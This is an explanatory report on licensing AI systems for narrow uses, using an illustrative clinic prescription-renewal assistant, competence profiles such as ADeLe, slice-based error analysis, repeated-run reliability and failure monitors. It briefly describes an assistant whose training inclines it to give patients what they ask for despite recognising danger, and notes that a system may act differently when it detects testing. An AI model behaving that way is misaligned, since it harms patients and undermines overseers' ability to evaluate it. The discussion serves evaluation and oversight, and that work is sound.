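# Licensing AI systems for specific uses: competence profiles, risk levels and operating domains

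## What it means to license an AI system for one setting

Licensing an AI system for one setting means permitting its use only for a stated task, by stated people, under stated conditions. Some regulators already restrict narrower systems this way. A permit for a driverless car can limit it to specified roads and weather, and some medical software is cleared for only one kind of scan. It is much less clear whether such licenses could work for systems that run on large language models, which will attempt nearly anything a user asks.

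The main reason for such licences is that AI systems are good at some tasks and poor at others, often within a single job. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a study of the coding agents that its own researchers use. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it write and run software over many steps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October the agents succeeded, without human help, at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and at 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

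Suppose a regulator had only one overall score for these agents. The score would depend heavily on the mix of tasks in the test. With equal numbers of the two kinds of task it would be 52%. With nine monitoring tasks in every ten it would be about 74%, and with one in ten about 30%, though the agents would be the same in every case. A regulator who required 50% and saw 52% would approve agents that fail at three out of four attempts to write serving code. A regulator who required 60% would refuse them, and would give up a monitor that works about four times in five. (Whether four times in five is good enough is a further question. It depends on what a missed fault costs and on whether anyone else is watching.)

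The two percentages cover tasks that researchers chose to hand to agents, which may not be typical of the work as a whole. OpenAI gave a similar warning that researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October, when success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. The percentages also depend on what counts as a success. For an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company had an AI agent classify the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report had involved at least one human intervention. For a regulator, an agent that gets human help is almost a different system from the same agent working alone.

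A single score can also be wrong because the test itself is faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) audited SWE-Bench Pro, a popular set of programming tests, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

Researchers call this unevenness "jagged" capability. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, partly explains it by how easily output can be checked. In software, a program can check the output and errors surface quickly, which gives developers a good signal to train on. Agents do worse in law, where checking an answer takes a qualified practitioner. The report also distinguishes capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently over repeated trials. A highly capable system can still change its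 answer when a user rewords the question.

### A clinic's assistant, and the basic terms

In a hypothetical example, a clinic wants an assistant that renews routine prescriptions. Patients write to it in ordinary language, and it reads their records and either renews the prescription or passes the request to a clinician.

The assistant runs on a general-purpose model, one that its developer did not train for a single task and that others adapt to many uses. The clinic did not build the model and probably cannot inspect it. Other organizations may be using the same model to draft contracts or tutor schoolchildren.

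A competence profile describes how well a system performs on each ability or type of task, instead of giving one overall score. A useful profile for the assistant would give separate results for matching a drug name to the record, reading a blood test, noticing an interaction between two drugs, and recognising that a patient has mentioned a new symptom. A high score on a medical licensing examination might be weak evidence of the last of these abilities.

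A deployment setting consists of the system's task, users, data, permitted actions, safeguards and surroundings. If a clinic that uses an AI assistant to renew prescriptions also lets it change doses, the setting is new, even though the software is identical.

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If the clinic's assistant wrongly passes a request to a clinician, the patient waits a day. If it wrongly renews a drug that a patient's failing kidneys can no longer clear, the patient may end up in hospital. Ten errors of the first kind and ten of the second give the same error rate but very different risks. The definition doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity, so a regulator has to decide that before it can compare settings.

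### Evaluation, certificate and licence

People often run these words together, but they name acts with different consequences.

An evaluation produces findings. Testers might give the assistant 1,000 old renewal requests and report that it agreed with the clinic's pharmacists on 970 of them. The finding does not settle whether 970 is enough, and nobody needs permission to make it or is bound by it afterwards. (Reid and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the whole practice of establishing that a system is fit for purpose, both at deployment and throughout its life.)

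A certificate adds a standard and someone who vouches for the result. A certifying body might attest that, on a given date, a given version of the assistant met a published requirement of 95% agreement. A buyer can rely on that, but in many markets a seller may sell the product without a certificate, and a certificate alone does not determine where the buyer may use the product.

A licence is permission from an authority that can also refuse it. Where the law requires a licence, using the system without one is an offence. The authority can attach conditions and can suspend or revoke the licence if the holder breaks them. A domain-restricted licence permits a system's use in only one stated setting, based on evidence about that setting. The authority will normally rely on evaluations and may accept certificates as part of the evidence, but it also has to judge whether the system is competent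 enough for the level of risk, a judgement that evaluations and certificates do not include.

The idea has support in both economics and medicine. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that markets may need a digital version of occupational licensing, with special training for agents that work in law, finance or the management of critical infrastructure. They leave open whether public or private bodies should issue the licences. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) note that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools under rules for medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks, and that language models do not fit easily within those rules. A bill before Congress when they wrote, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI systems prescribe without a human signature, a step they thought might still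 be too ambitious.

One proposal is to treat a clinical AI system somewhat like a doctor. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how systems would be disciplined. "Digital boards" would hear complaints, put a system on probation, require patches or extra guardrails, and suspend or revoke its licence. Under a restricted licence, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for harm. As a system gained autonomy, liability would shift towards its developer. Penn LDI also reports that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter have since endorsed licensing, especially for clinical systems that set their own goals and act without supervision.

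### What the clinic's licence would state

A narrow licence for the renewal assistant would first describe the setting. The entries below are illustrative, and a regulator would debate each one.

| Part of the setting | Terms of the licence |
|---|---|
| Task | Renewal of an existing prescription at an unchanged dose |
| Users | Adult patients of the clinic who are not pregnant |
| Data | The clinic's own records: current drugs, allergies, recent blood tests, date of the last review |
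| Permitted actions | Renewing any of 40 listed drugs for up to 90 days; passing every other request to a clinician |
| Safeguards | Separate, conventional software that blocks any drug or dose off the list; a pharmacist who checks a weekly sample |
| Surroundings | One clinic, during opening hours, with a clinician on duty |

In automated driving, engineers call the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work properly its operational design domain (ODD). Much of the table would serve as an ODD for the clinic.

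The licence would then have to cover what the system does when a case falls outside its licensed domain. Suppose a patient asks for more lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure. The drug is on the list, the dose has not changed, and a kidney test from four months ago was normal, so the assistant renews it. A second patient asks for the same drug at the same dose but adds that she has fainted twice this week. This is a domain exit, meaning that conditions have left the licensed domain while the system is running. The licence should name a safe fallback, the state the system enters when it cannot continue. In this case, the assistant would leave the prescription alone and alert the clinician on duty. The conventional software in the table would not catch the problem, since her drug and dose are both on the list. Catching it requires a system that can read her message and recognise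 that the fainting matters.

In the licence itself, the regulator would specify the exact version of the model, the instructions the clinic gives it and the software around it, and would record the evidence behind the approval. It would set an expiry date and invalidation rules, which list the changes or events that end the licence or require new tests. These might include a new version of the model or a second serious error within a month. The regulator would also name who must report errors and who answers for them, which under the scheme from Bressman and colleagues would be the clinic and its supervising clinician.

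### The six premises

The case for licensing AI systems in this way depends on six premises. Supporters seldom list them together, and a person could easily accept some and doubt the others.

1. Competence is uneven but predictable. The argument needs both halves. If competence were even, one score would do and a general licence would be simpler. If it were uneven in ways nobody could foresee, good results on last month's renewals would be a poor guide to next month's. Testers at the clinic must be able to tell in advance, at least roughly, which requests the assistant will get wrong.

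2. A regulator can grade the risk of a setting. Someone has to be able to place the renewal of thyroid tablets below the renewal of a blood thinner, and to place both on a scale with settings outside medicine. The EU's AI Act does a coarse version of this: as *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* explains, it sorts uses into four tiers, from minimal risk to prohibited. The grade then decides how much competence to demand. Reid and colleagues state the usual principle, that a higher failure rate may be acceptable where the potential harm is minor.

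3. The setting has boundaries that someone can write down, and the system stays inside them. Writing them down is the easier part for the clinic. Keeping to them is harder with a language model, because a patient can type anything into the renewal box. Reid and colleagues found companies attempting something similar of their own accord, with customer-service agents that follow a handbook and refuse to answer when they find no relevant source. The price is an agent with less freedom to solve problems.

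4. Developers and regulators can gather enough evidence. They must be able to do so before wide use and at a cost that leaves the product worth having. Rare errors are the difficulty. If the assistant makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 renewals, a test of 1,000 renewals has about a 90% chance of containing no such mistake at all.

5. The evidence stays valid as the system changes. The model's developer may update it every few months, the clinic may rewrite its instructions, and medical guidelines will move. This premise holds if invalidation rules can separate the changes that matter from those that do not, so that the clinic neither repeats every test after each small update nor relies on results from a system that no longer exists.

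6. Control by setting catches the harms that matter. A licence for the clinic covers what the assistant does at the clinic. It does not cover someone who uses the same model at home with no licence at all, nor is it designed for harms that appear only across many settings at once. Hadfield and Koh point out that copies of one agent may make the same mistake in many firms, so that the errors do not average out. If 1,000 clinics each hold a sound licence for the same assistant, one flaw in the model could still reach patients at all of them in the same week. The premise is that harms of these kinds are small beside those that arise within a setting, or that other rules deal with them.

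## Competence profiles and how well they predict performance

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is one of the most developed methods for predicting which cases an AI system will get wrong. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues published it in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, April 2026; preprint March 2025). They rate what each test question demands on 18 scales to produce its demand profile, measure each model on the same scales to produce its competence profile, and compare the two.

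Asking people who know the system is a poor alternative, because people are bad at predicting how it will perform. In their supplementary information, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) cite a test by Nicholas Carlini in which people forecast GPT-4's performance only marginally better than chance. They also cite Vafa and colleagues, who found that people tend to overestimate language models, particularly larger ones when the stakes are high.

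### How ADeLe builds a profile

ADeLe starts with 18 written rubrics. Eleven describe general abilities, such as logical reasoning or picking out relevant information. Five describe areas of knowledge, one of which, applied sciences, includes medicine and law. The last two, atypicality and volume, describe things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in a textbook, and volume reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. A nineteenth number, unguessability, measures how hard it is to be right by luck, and is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

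Each rubric runs from level 0 (no demand) to level 5+. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l*−1) can answer a question at level *l*, so nearly everyone can answer at level 1, one person in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Using the same rule on every scale is meant to make a 4 in logic comparable with a 4 in chemistry. However, the team has not calibrated the levels against real people, and one of its examples fits the rule badly. In the Sally–Anne puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The paper suggests that this may be level 4 for modelling other minds, which would mean that only about one person in 1,000 could answer correctly, although most five-year-olds can.

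A language model, GPT-4o, then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 published benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check these, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions per rubric and settled their disagreements by discussion. Agreement between their consensus ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

The team kept only questions with an objectively right answer that software could grade. Near the end it also dropped about 12% of the remaining questions, mostly because two grading models gave conflicting verdicts on GPT-4o's answers. This filtering makes sense for building a measuring instrument, but it removes questions like the clinic's most awkward messages, which two good clinicians might handle differently.

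Next, the model under test answers all the questions. To measure its knowledge of natural science, the team selects the questions where no other demand is higher than the demand for that knowledge, groups them by the level of that demand, and plots the share that the model gets right at each level. The share falls as the level rises. The team fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the points and defines the model's ability as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success.

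For Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, that level was 4.3, and its average accuracy on the same questions was 62%. If the testers had repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times each, the average would have dropped below 40%, but the ability level would have stayed at 4.3. So the method avoids the problem with OpenAI's coding agents, whose overall score would depend on the mix of tasks.

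Under the 50% convention, a model with an ability of 4 fails half the questions at level 4. A regulator who wants 99% success needs a model whose ability is well above the demand, and the size of the gap depends on how steep the curve is. With a standard logistic curve (slope 1), the gap would have to be about 4.6 levels, which is nearly the whole current scale.

A preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) gives a small example of how to use a profile. A system has four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2), and a task makes demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The system is predicted to fail because its second ability is 2 and the task needs 4, although its other abilities are sufficient. Subtracting each demand from the matching ability gives +1, −2, +3 and +2. These differences average +1, which would predict success, so the prediction depends on the rule for combining abilities.

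Demand profiles are useful even before anyone tests a system, because they show what a benchmark measures. One model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 90.5% on one set of mathematics questions and 13.3% on another. Both sets supposedly test mathematical reasoning, but the second makes much higher demands. Scores on MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, turned out to depend largely on whether a model can find the right details in a long patient note. A regulator who took a high score as proof of skill in medical arithmetic would be misreading it, although the clinic's assistant does also need to search notes.

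### How well the profiles predict

To forecast performance, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models. Each predictor is a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. It takes the 19 numbers for a question, but not the question's text, and outputs the probability that the model will answer correctly.

They judged the predictors by two measures. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

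The second measure is calibration error. Evaluators sort the predictions into ten bins by predicted probability (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), then compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of questions the model got right. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If a predictor gives every question the same 70%, and the model gets 70% of them right, its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. It predicts the model's overall accuracy correctly but can't help decide which requests to send to a clinician.

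The team ran three tests. In the easiest, the predictor had trained on other questions from the same tasks. In the second, the team withheld whole tasks from training, and in the third, whole benchmarks. It compared the results with those of two predictors that work from the question's text: a fine-tuned Llama model and a simpler one that uses averaged word representations. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate of the 15 models, and calibration error is in brackets.

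| Questions | Predictor using demands | Fine-tuned Llama | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.81 (0.03) |
| Withheld tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.74 (0.05) |
| Withheld benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.69 (0.12) | 0.48 (0.11) |

Predictions based on the demand ratings stay more accurate than the alternatives as the questions become less familiar. Once the ratings exist, training the predictor takes about four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model.

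The bottom row probably matters most for licensing. No benchmark included prescription renewals at one particular clinic, so a regulator working from a general profile would be in the same position as in the third test. An AUROC of 0.75 means that if we pair a request the assistant gets wrong with one it gets right, the wrong one looks safer in one pair out of four. The profile is therefore informative, but it can't reliably identify which requests will go wrong.

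The calibration figure looks better, and a regulator deciding whether to approve a setting may care more about the total than about single cases. But if the licence requires 95% agreement with the pharmacists, an error of four percentage points could mean 91% agreement, with nearly twice as many mistakes as the licence allows. The error for a single new setting could also be larger than the average suggests, because overestimates on one benchmark and underestimates on another can cancel within a bin.

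Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers by one of the institutions behind the work, reports that the method predicts how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks with roughly 88% accuracy. That number matches the paper's AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but AUROC is not the share of correct predictions. On withheld benchmarks, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.83.

Predictability also varied between kinds of model. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, was the most accurate of the 15. The AUROC for predicting its performance fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on withheld benchmarks, a much bigger drop than GPT-4o's. The team blames a shortage of very hard questions, which left too few failures to learn from, and gaps in the combinations of demands that the training questions cover. Both explanations are plausible, and more questions could fix both problems.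 But all 15 models are now old (the tested version of o1 dates from December 2024), and today's leading systems are more like o1 than like GPT-4o. The 0.71 may therefore be a better guide to them than the average of 0.75, at least until someone repeats the test with harder questions.

In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues also trained a predictor on atypicality, volume and unguessability alone, with no information about reasoning or knowledge. It still scored 0.74 on familiar tasks, 0.70 on withheld tasks and 0.64 on withheld benchmarks. So a fair part of the predictability of failures comes from some questions being long, unusual or hard to guess. Adding the ability demands raises each score by about 0.10. But removing those three features from the full predictor lowered its scores by only 0.01 or 0.02, so the ability ratings seem to carry much of the same information.

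A version with no trained predictor turns each difference between ability and demand into a probability and combines the results. Its AUROC was 0.76 and its calibration error was 0.11, so it would rank cases fairly well, but its percentages are not reliable enough to take at face value. A regulator could check such a formula by hand, which is an advantage in a licensing decision.

### Combining abilities: the Cambridge pipeline

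*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) applied the same idea to jobs, using newer models and a new set of rubrics. Three of its five authors had also worked on the *Nature* paper. Its main check was on simulated systems, so it isn't a replication of the forecasting results.

Their statistical model is a measurement layout, a type of model that infers a system's hidden abilities from the demands of each question and whether the system passed it. For each ability, the model calculates a margin, which is the ability minus the demand. If the system's planning ability is 4 and the question has a planning demand of 2, the margin is +2. The model ignores abilities that are irrelevant to the question and combines the remaining margins into one number. It then adds an intercept (a constant that shifts all the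 predictions up or down) and converts the result *z* into a probability of success, 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The two extreme ways to pool margins are to average them, which suits cases where strengths make up for weaknesses, and to take the smallest, which suits cases where every ability is indispensable. For a question with margins of +2 and −1 and an intercept of zero, the average is +0.5, which gives a 62% chance of success, while the smallest margin gives 27%. Prunty and colleagues use a compromise, a "soft minimum" that leans towards the weakest ability. At their chosen setting, it gives about 41% for the same question.

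For the clinic, the margins might be +2 for understanding the patient's message and −1 for knowing how two drugs interact. Understanding the message doesn't make up for not knowing about the interaction, so 27% seems closer to the truth. Other abilities might well substitute for each other, such as recalling a guideline and finding it in the patient's record. The right rule probably varies from task to task, and a licence based on the wrong one could rely on a performance prediction that is off by a factor of two.

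The choice of the soft minimum doesn't settle this. The team invented 20 artificial systems with known abilities, simulated their answers, and looked for the pooling rule that best recovered those abilities. The correlation between true and recovered abilities was 0.79 with averaging and 0.84 at the chosen setting. But the simulation and the analysis assumed the same rule each time, so the exercise shows that the method can recover a profile if real systems behave as the model assumes. The team left the question of whether they do to future work. The hand-checkable formula in the *Nature* supplement provides slight evidence from real models, since a rule that gives some extra weight to the weak abilities scored 0.76, compared with 0.74 for the plain average.

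When the model fits a separate intercept for each system, raising every ability and lowering the intercept by the same amount leaves all the predictions unchanged. The data can then show a system's relative strengths, such as recalling facts better than it plans, but not its overall level of ability. In the simulations, the correlation between true and recovered overall level was 0.12 with separate intercepts and 0.98 with one intercept shared across all the systems. So a rule such as "planning ability of at least 4" would mean little unless the regulator also fixed the intercept. It would be safer to set the threshold on the predicted rate of success.

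### What the six systems and 410 employees showed

Prunty and colleagues profiled three Gemini models from Google and three smaller models from OpenAI on 19,535 questions. All six had similar profiles, with the highest scores in factual memory, language and social understanding, and the lowest in planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight). Scores differed much more between abilities than between systems. On the team's logarithmic scale, factual memory averaged 5.6 and object permanence 0.3, while the systems' overall averages ranged only from about 2.6 to 3.7. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly for planning, where it scored 4.3 and the runner-up scored 2.4.

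This supports half of the first premise. Competence is uneven, and the pattern is similar across two companies' models, so a regulator would not have to assess each new model from scratch.

To find out what jobs require, the team surveyed employees in six kinds of work, from warehousing to programming, and kept 410 responses after quality checks. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, then designed a "robot helper" for each activity by picking five essential abilities and dividing 100 points among them. Planning, language and three kinds of memory ranked near the top for almost every activity.

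The team calculated a suitability score that was in effect an average of the system's abilities, weighted by the employees' points. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and the order of the other systems hardly changed from one activity to the next.

A system that scores as the most suitable for every task may still not be good enough for some of them, so there is still a reason to license it task by task. The suitability score was not designed to test this. It weights each ability by its importance to the task but ignores the level the task requires. Suppose a job puts 90% of the weight on language and 10% on spotting drug interactions. A system at level 5 in language and 0 in interactions scores 4.5, while a system at level 4 in both scores 4.0. The first system scores higher even though it can't spot drug interactions, which the job requires.

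The paper acknowledges this limit and offers the score as a way to shortlist systems for a trial, much as an aptitude test shortlists applicants who will still serve a probationary period. The activities are also very broad. "Computer use" would cover both the monitoring that OpenAI's agents did well and the serving code that they mostly got wrong.

They note that it would be better to rate the demands of real workplace tasks with the same rubrics as the test questions, but they judged this impractical for whole organizations because most jobs have no collection of example tasks to rate. It is easier for a narrow licence. The clinic has thousands of old renewal requests on file, and a language model could rate them all in a day or so, with a pharmacist checking a sample. This would produce a demand profile of the actual setting, including its rare hard cases if the file is long enough.

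Even then, the rubrics could mislead, because they describe what a task demands of a person, and a language model may do the task differently. Prunty and colleagues give the example of coding, where people rely on planning and models often succeed by matching patterns. Only results from real use can show where the rubrics mislead.

### What a profile leaves out

Both question sets have few hard questions. ADeLe has few good questions at level 5 or above, and its ability scores above 5 for strong models are extrapolations. In the Cambridge set, no question reaches level 5 on any of the final dimensions, and 97% of the language demands are at level 1 or 2. The profiles are therefore least precise for the strongest systems, which people will most want to license for difficult work.

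The Cambridge team started with 18 abilities and had two language models independently rate how much each question demanded of each ability. For two abilities, the models' ratings were almost unrelated, so the team dropped both from the profile. One was attention and inhibitory control, and the other was prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. The team then merged the remaining 16 into eight because questions that demanded one ability often demanded others too. A renewal assistant needs both of the dropped abilities. It has to ignore a chatty patient's irrelevant details, and it has to remember to look at the blood test once the patient has answered its question.

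The profiles also describe models answering written questions on their own. The clinic's licence would cover the model together with its instructions and surrounding software, which can supply an ability that the model lacks. For example, a program that tracks which patients' tests are outstanding greatly reduces the model's need for prospective memory. It would make more sense to profile the whole assistant, which means repeating the profiling whenever the surrounding software changes.

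Such profiles also cannot predict the unreliability that Reid and colleagues describe. Two wordings of a request, or two runs of the same request, would normally get the same demand ratings even when the model's answers differ.

The largest omission from a competence profile is disposition, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do when it tries. An assistant might be able to recognize that two fainting spells matter and still renew the prescription, because its training has made it inclined to give patients what they ask for. A competence profile would not reveal this problem. Better abilities would not fix it either, and they could make a badly disposed system more harmful.

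Zhou and colleagues encourage others to extend the rubrics to propensities and values, and one of the paper's co-authors, in *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, calls the extension to propensities particularly exciting for research on alignment and control. Prunty and colleagues expect that decisions about where to use AI will come to depend more on traits such as risk tolerance, persistence and the response to ambiguity. The same mathematics may not carry over to these traits. More logical ability is always at least as good as less, so it makes sense to set a minimum. The right amount of caution, however, differs between settings, and an assistant that refers every request to a clinician is too cautious to be useful. A system may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, which matters more for measuring propensities than for measuring most abilities.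 For now, a licence would need evidence of how the system behaves, separate from its competence profile.

### Is a weaker but more predictable system better?

Prunty and colleagues claim that a less capable system with systematic failures is "substantially more deployable" than one with a higher score and unpredictable failures. If true, this would change what regulators look for. A clinic that can predict a system's failures can route the risky cases to people, but otherwise it must check everything or accept the risk. They cite earlier work for the claim and do not test it themselves.

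The reasoning is sound, but its conclusion depends on how predictable the failures are and how much weaker the more predictable system is. Suppose the clinic gets 1,000 requests and has time to check 200, and that its staff correct every mistake they see. System A makes 100 mistakes, and a predictor picks out the 200 riskiest requests for checking. System B makes 50 mistakes at random, so the clinic has to choose which 200 requests to check at random. The figures for A assume that the predictor's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

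| System | Mistakes before checking | Mistakes left after 200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| B, failures at random | 50 | 40 |
| A, AUROC of 0.75 | 100 | about 50 |
| A, AUROC of 0.84 | 100 | about 35 |
| A, AUROC of 0.95 | 100 | about 12 |

At 0.84, the ADeLe figure for familiar tasks, the weaker system, A, is slightly better. At 0.75, the figure for unfamiliar benchmarks, the clinic would do better with B, whose failures it cannot foresee. If B made 90 mistakes instead of 50, A would be better in every row. The count also treats all mistakes as equally serious. If the few mistakes the predictor misses include those about patients with failing kidneys, A could be the worse choice even at 0.95.

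So the claim seems right where developers have already collected a good deal of evidence, and doubtful in new settings. Before preferring the more predictable system, a regulator would need to see how well someone can predict its failures on the clinic's own requests.

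## Finding where, how often and how badly a system fails

Failure diagnostics are tests that show under what conditions a system fails, how often, and with what consequences. A competence profile identifies those conditions only roughly and gives little information about frequency or consequences. A regulator could learn more by breaking error rates down by type of case, running the same case several times, counting harmful errors separately, and testing whether the system declines to answer when it should.

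### Error rates by slice

A slice is a subset of cases that share a feature, such as all the renewal requests from patients with kidney disease. If the clinic's assistant handles 98% of 1,000 old requests correctly, but only 80% of the 50 from these patients, those 50 requests account for 10 of its 20 errors. It is right on 98.9% of the other 950. A regulator who looked only at the total would license the assistant for patients on whom it fails one time in five. A regulator who knew about the slice could make the licence send those patients to a clinician. The assistant would then handle 5% fewer requests and make half as many errors.

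Finding the slice is harder. Early methods searched the labels already attached to the data, as *BehaviorBox* (2025) recounts, so they could find a slice only if someone had recorded the relevant feature. A clinic's database has a field for age but probably none for "mentions a symptom in passing". Later methods look for groups of similar errors, and a person then works out what the errors in each group have in common. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Wald and colleagues used software to choose which errors to show a human annotator. On several slices of a test about toxic comments, the best methods did well with 2–10% of the labels. *CB-SLICE* (2026) adds that a useful slice should isolate one kind of failure. "Patients over 75" might mix errors about kidney function with errors about long drug lists, which need different remedies.

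Anyone who checks 40 features on 150 requests will probably find one on which the assistant looks bad by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) offers a procedure called JANUS to guard against this. JANUS splits the cases into two parts. In the first, it compares the error rate with and without each feature, then shuffles the feature labels at random to see how large a gap chance can produce. Suppose 5 of 100 shuffled features show a gap of 20 points or more. Chance alone would then produce about two such gaps among 40 real features, so if four real features show one, about half of them are probably flukes. JANUS raises the minimum gap until the estimated share of flukes is at most 10%. Each surviving gap must then reappear in the second part, at 10 points or more.

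In one trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in linked tables and got 102 of 160 right. Its error rate was 65% when getting from a project to its code took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. JANUS confirmed this gap, which the team had built in. On samples from two public benchmarks it confirmed nothing, but that is weak reassurance. In simulations with samples of the same size, JANUS caught a real gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and the gap had to reach at least 36 points before it was caught in about 80% of runs. (A standard statistical correction found the same patterns and raised fewer false alarms.)

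The simulated slices also held half of all cases. The clinic's kidney patients account for one request in twenty, so a test of 160 requests would include about eight of theirs, and the assistant would have a one-in-six chance of getting all eight right. Collecting extra cases helps only with slices that testers already suspect.

The kinds of cases in which a system fails also change when the model changes. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2025 on 150 customer-service tasks at a simulated online shop. The best model failed about 40% of them, a figure that is now out of date, but the kinds of failure are still informative. Weaker models misused their tools, for instance by entering "gold" as a customer's ID when asked for customers in the gold loyalty tier. Stronger models mostly failed to infer unstated information. When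 a customer asked for a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived, GPT-5 did not recognise the request as a return. This is worryingly similar to missing the importance of fainting when a patient mentions it while asking for her tablets.

### Are easy cases safe?

If easy requests were safe, a regulator could license the assistant for whatever a pharmacist finds simple. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The models did addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text-editing tasks, each in 15 wordings. The team graded the difficulty of every question by how likely people thought an average person was to fail it.

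The models made more errors on questions that people thought hard. But they also failed on very simple ones, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty. With few exceptions, such as GPT-4 on easy science questions, the team found no level of difficulty at which errors became improbable. Early models had often given no usable answer to questions they couldn't handle. GPT-4 almost always gave one, so plausible mistakes replaced many of the non-answers. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, so there was no safe level of difficulty even with human supervision.

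The study left out models that use tools or reason at length, which now include most of the systems that anyone would want to license. Later work suggests that the problem has shrunk but not gone away. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cleaned up several benchmarks of simple tasks and found that faulty questions had caused most of the apparent errors on most of them. Almost every leading model of the time still made real mistakes on almost every benchmark. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam with and without a red herring. The red herring lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, and accuracy fell most on problems that the models had rated as easy. So a licence limited to easy cases would still need test results on those cases, including some with distracting details.

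### Running the same case again

A system that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9^8), if the runs are independent. A patient who renews a prescription every 90 days makes about eight requests in two years. Even if the system handles 98% of requests correctly, about one such patient in seven would experience at least one error.

It matters a good deal whether failures are independent. If the assistant always succeeds with nine patients and always fails with the tenth, its average is also 90%, but nine patients in ten get through all eight renewals safely. The clinic could then exclude the tenth patient, which it couldn't do if failures were independent and could affect anyone. Testers can tell the two cases apart only by repeating the same request.

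Failures in real systems seem to cluster partly on particular instructions. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested models on ten variants of each prompt and counted a success only if the model handled all ten. On instructions about the number of words to write, GPT-5 fell from 96% on a single prompt to 88% on all ten. If its failures were independent, it would have fallen to 66%. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, fell from 83% to 40%, where independence would predict 16%. Even with this clustering, testing only one variant of each prompt makes a model look more reliable than it is.

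*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing and handling files, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. For a task with success rate *p*, the paper's consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

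Consistency was low for every model, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, even with deliberate randomness turned off wherever developers allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

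### Hard tasks and unlucky runs

If an agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on another, a monitor might watch each run and stop the bad ones. Developers of such monitors often report AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, October 2026) examines what those figures measure.

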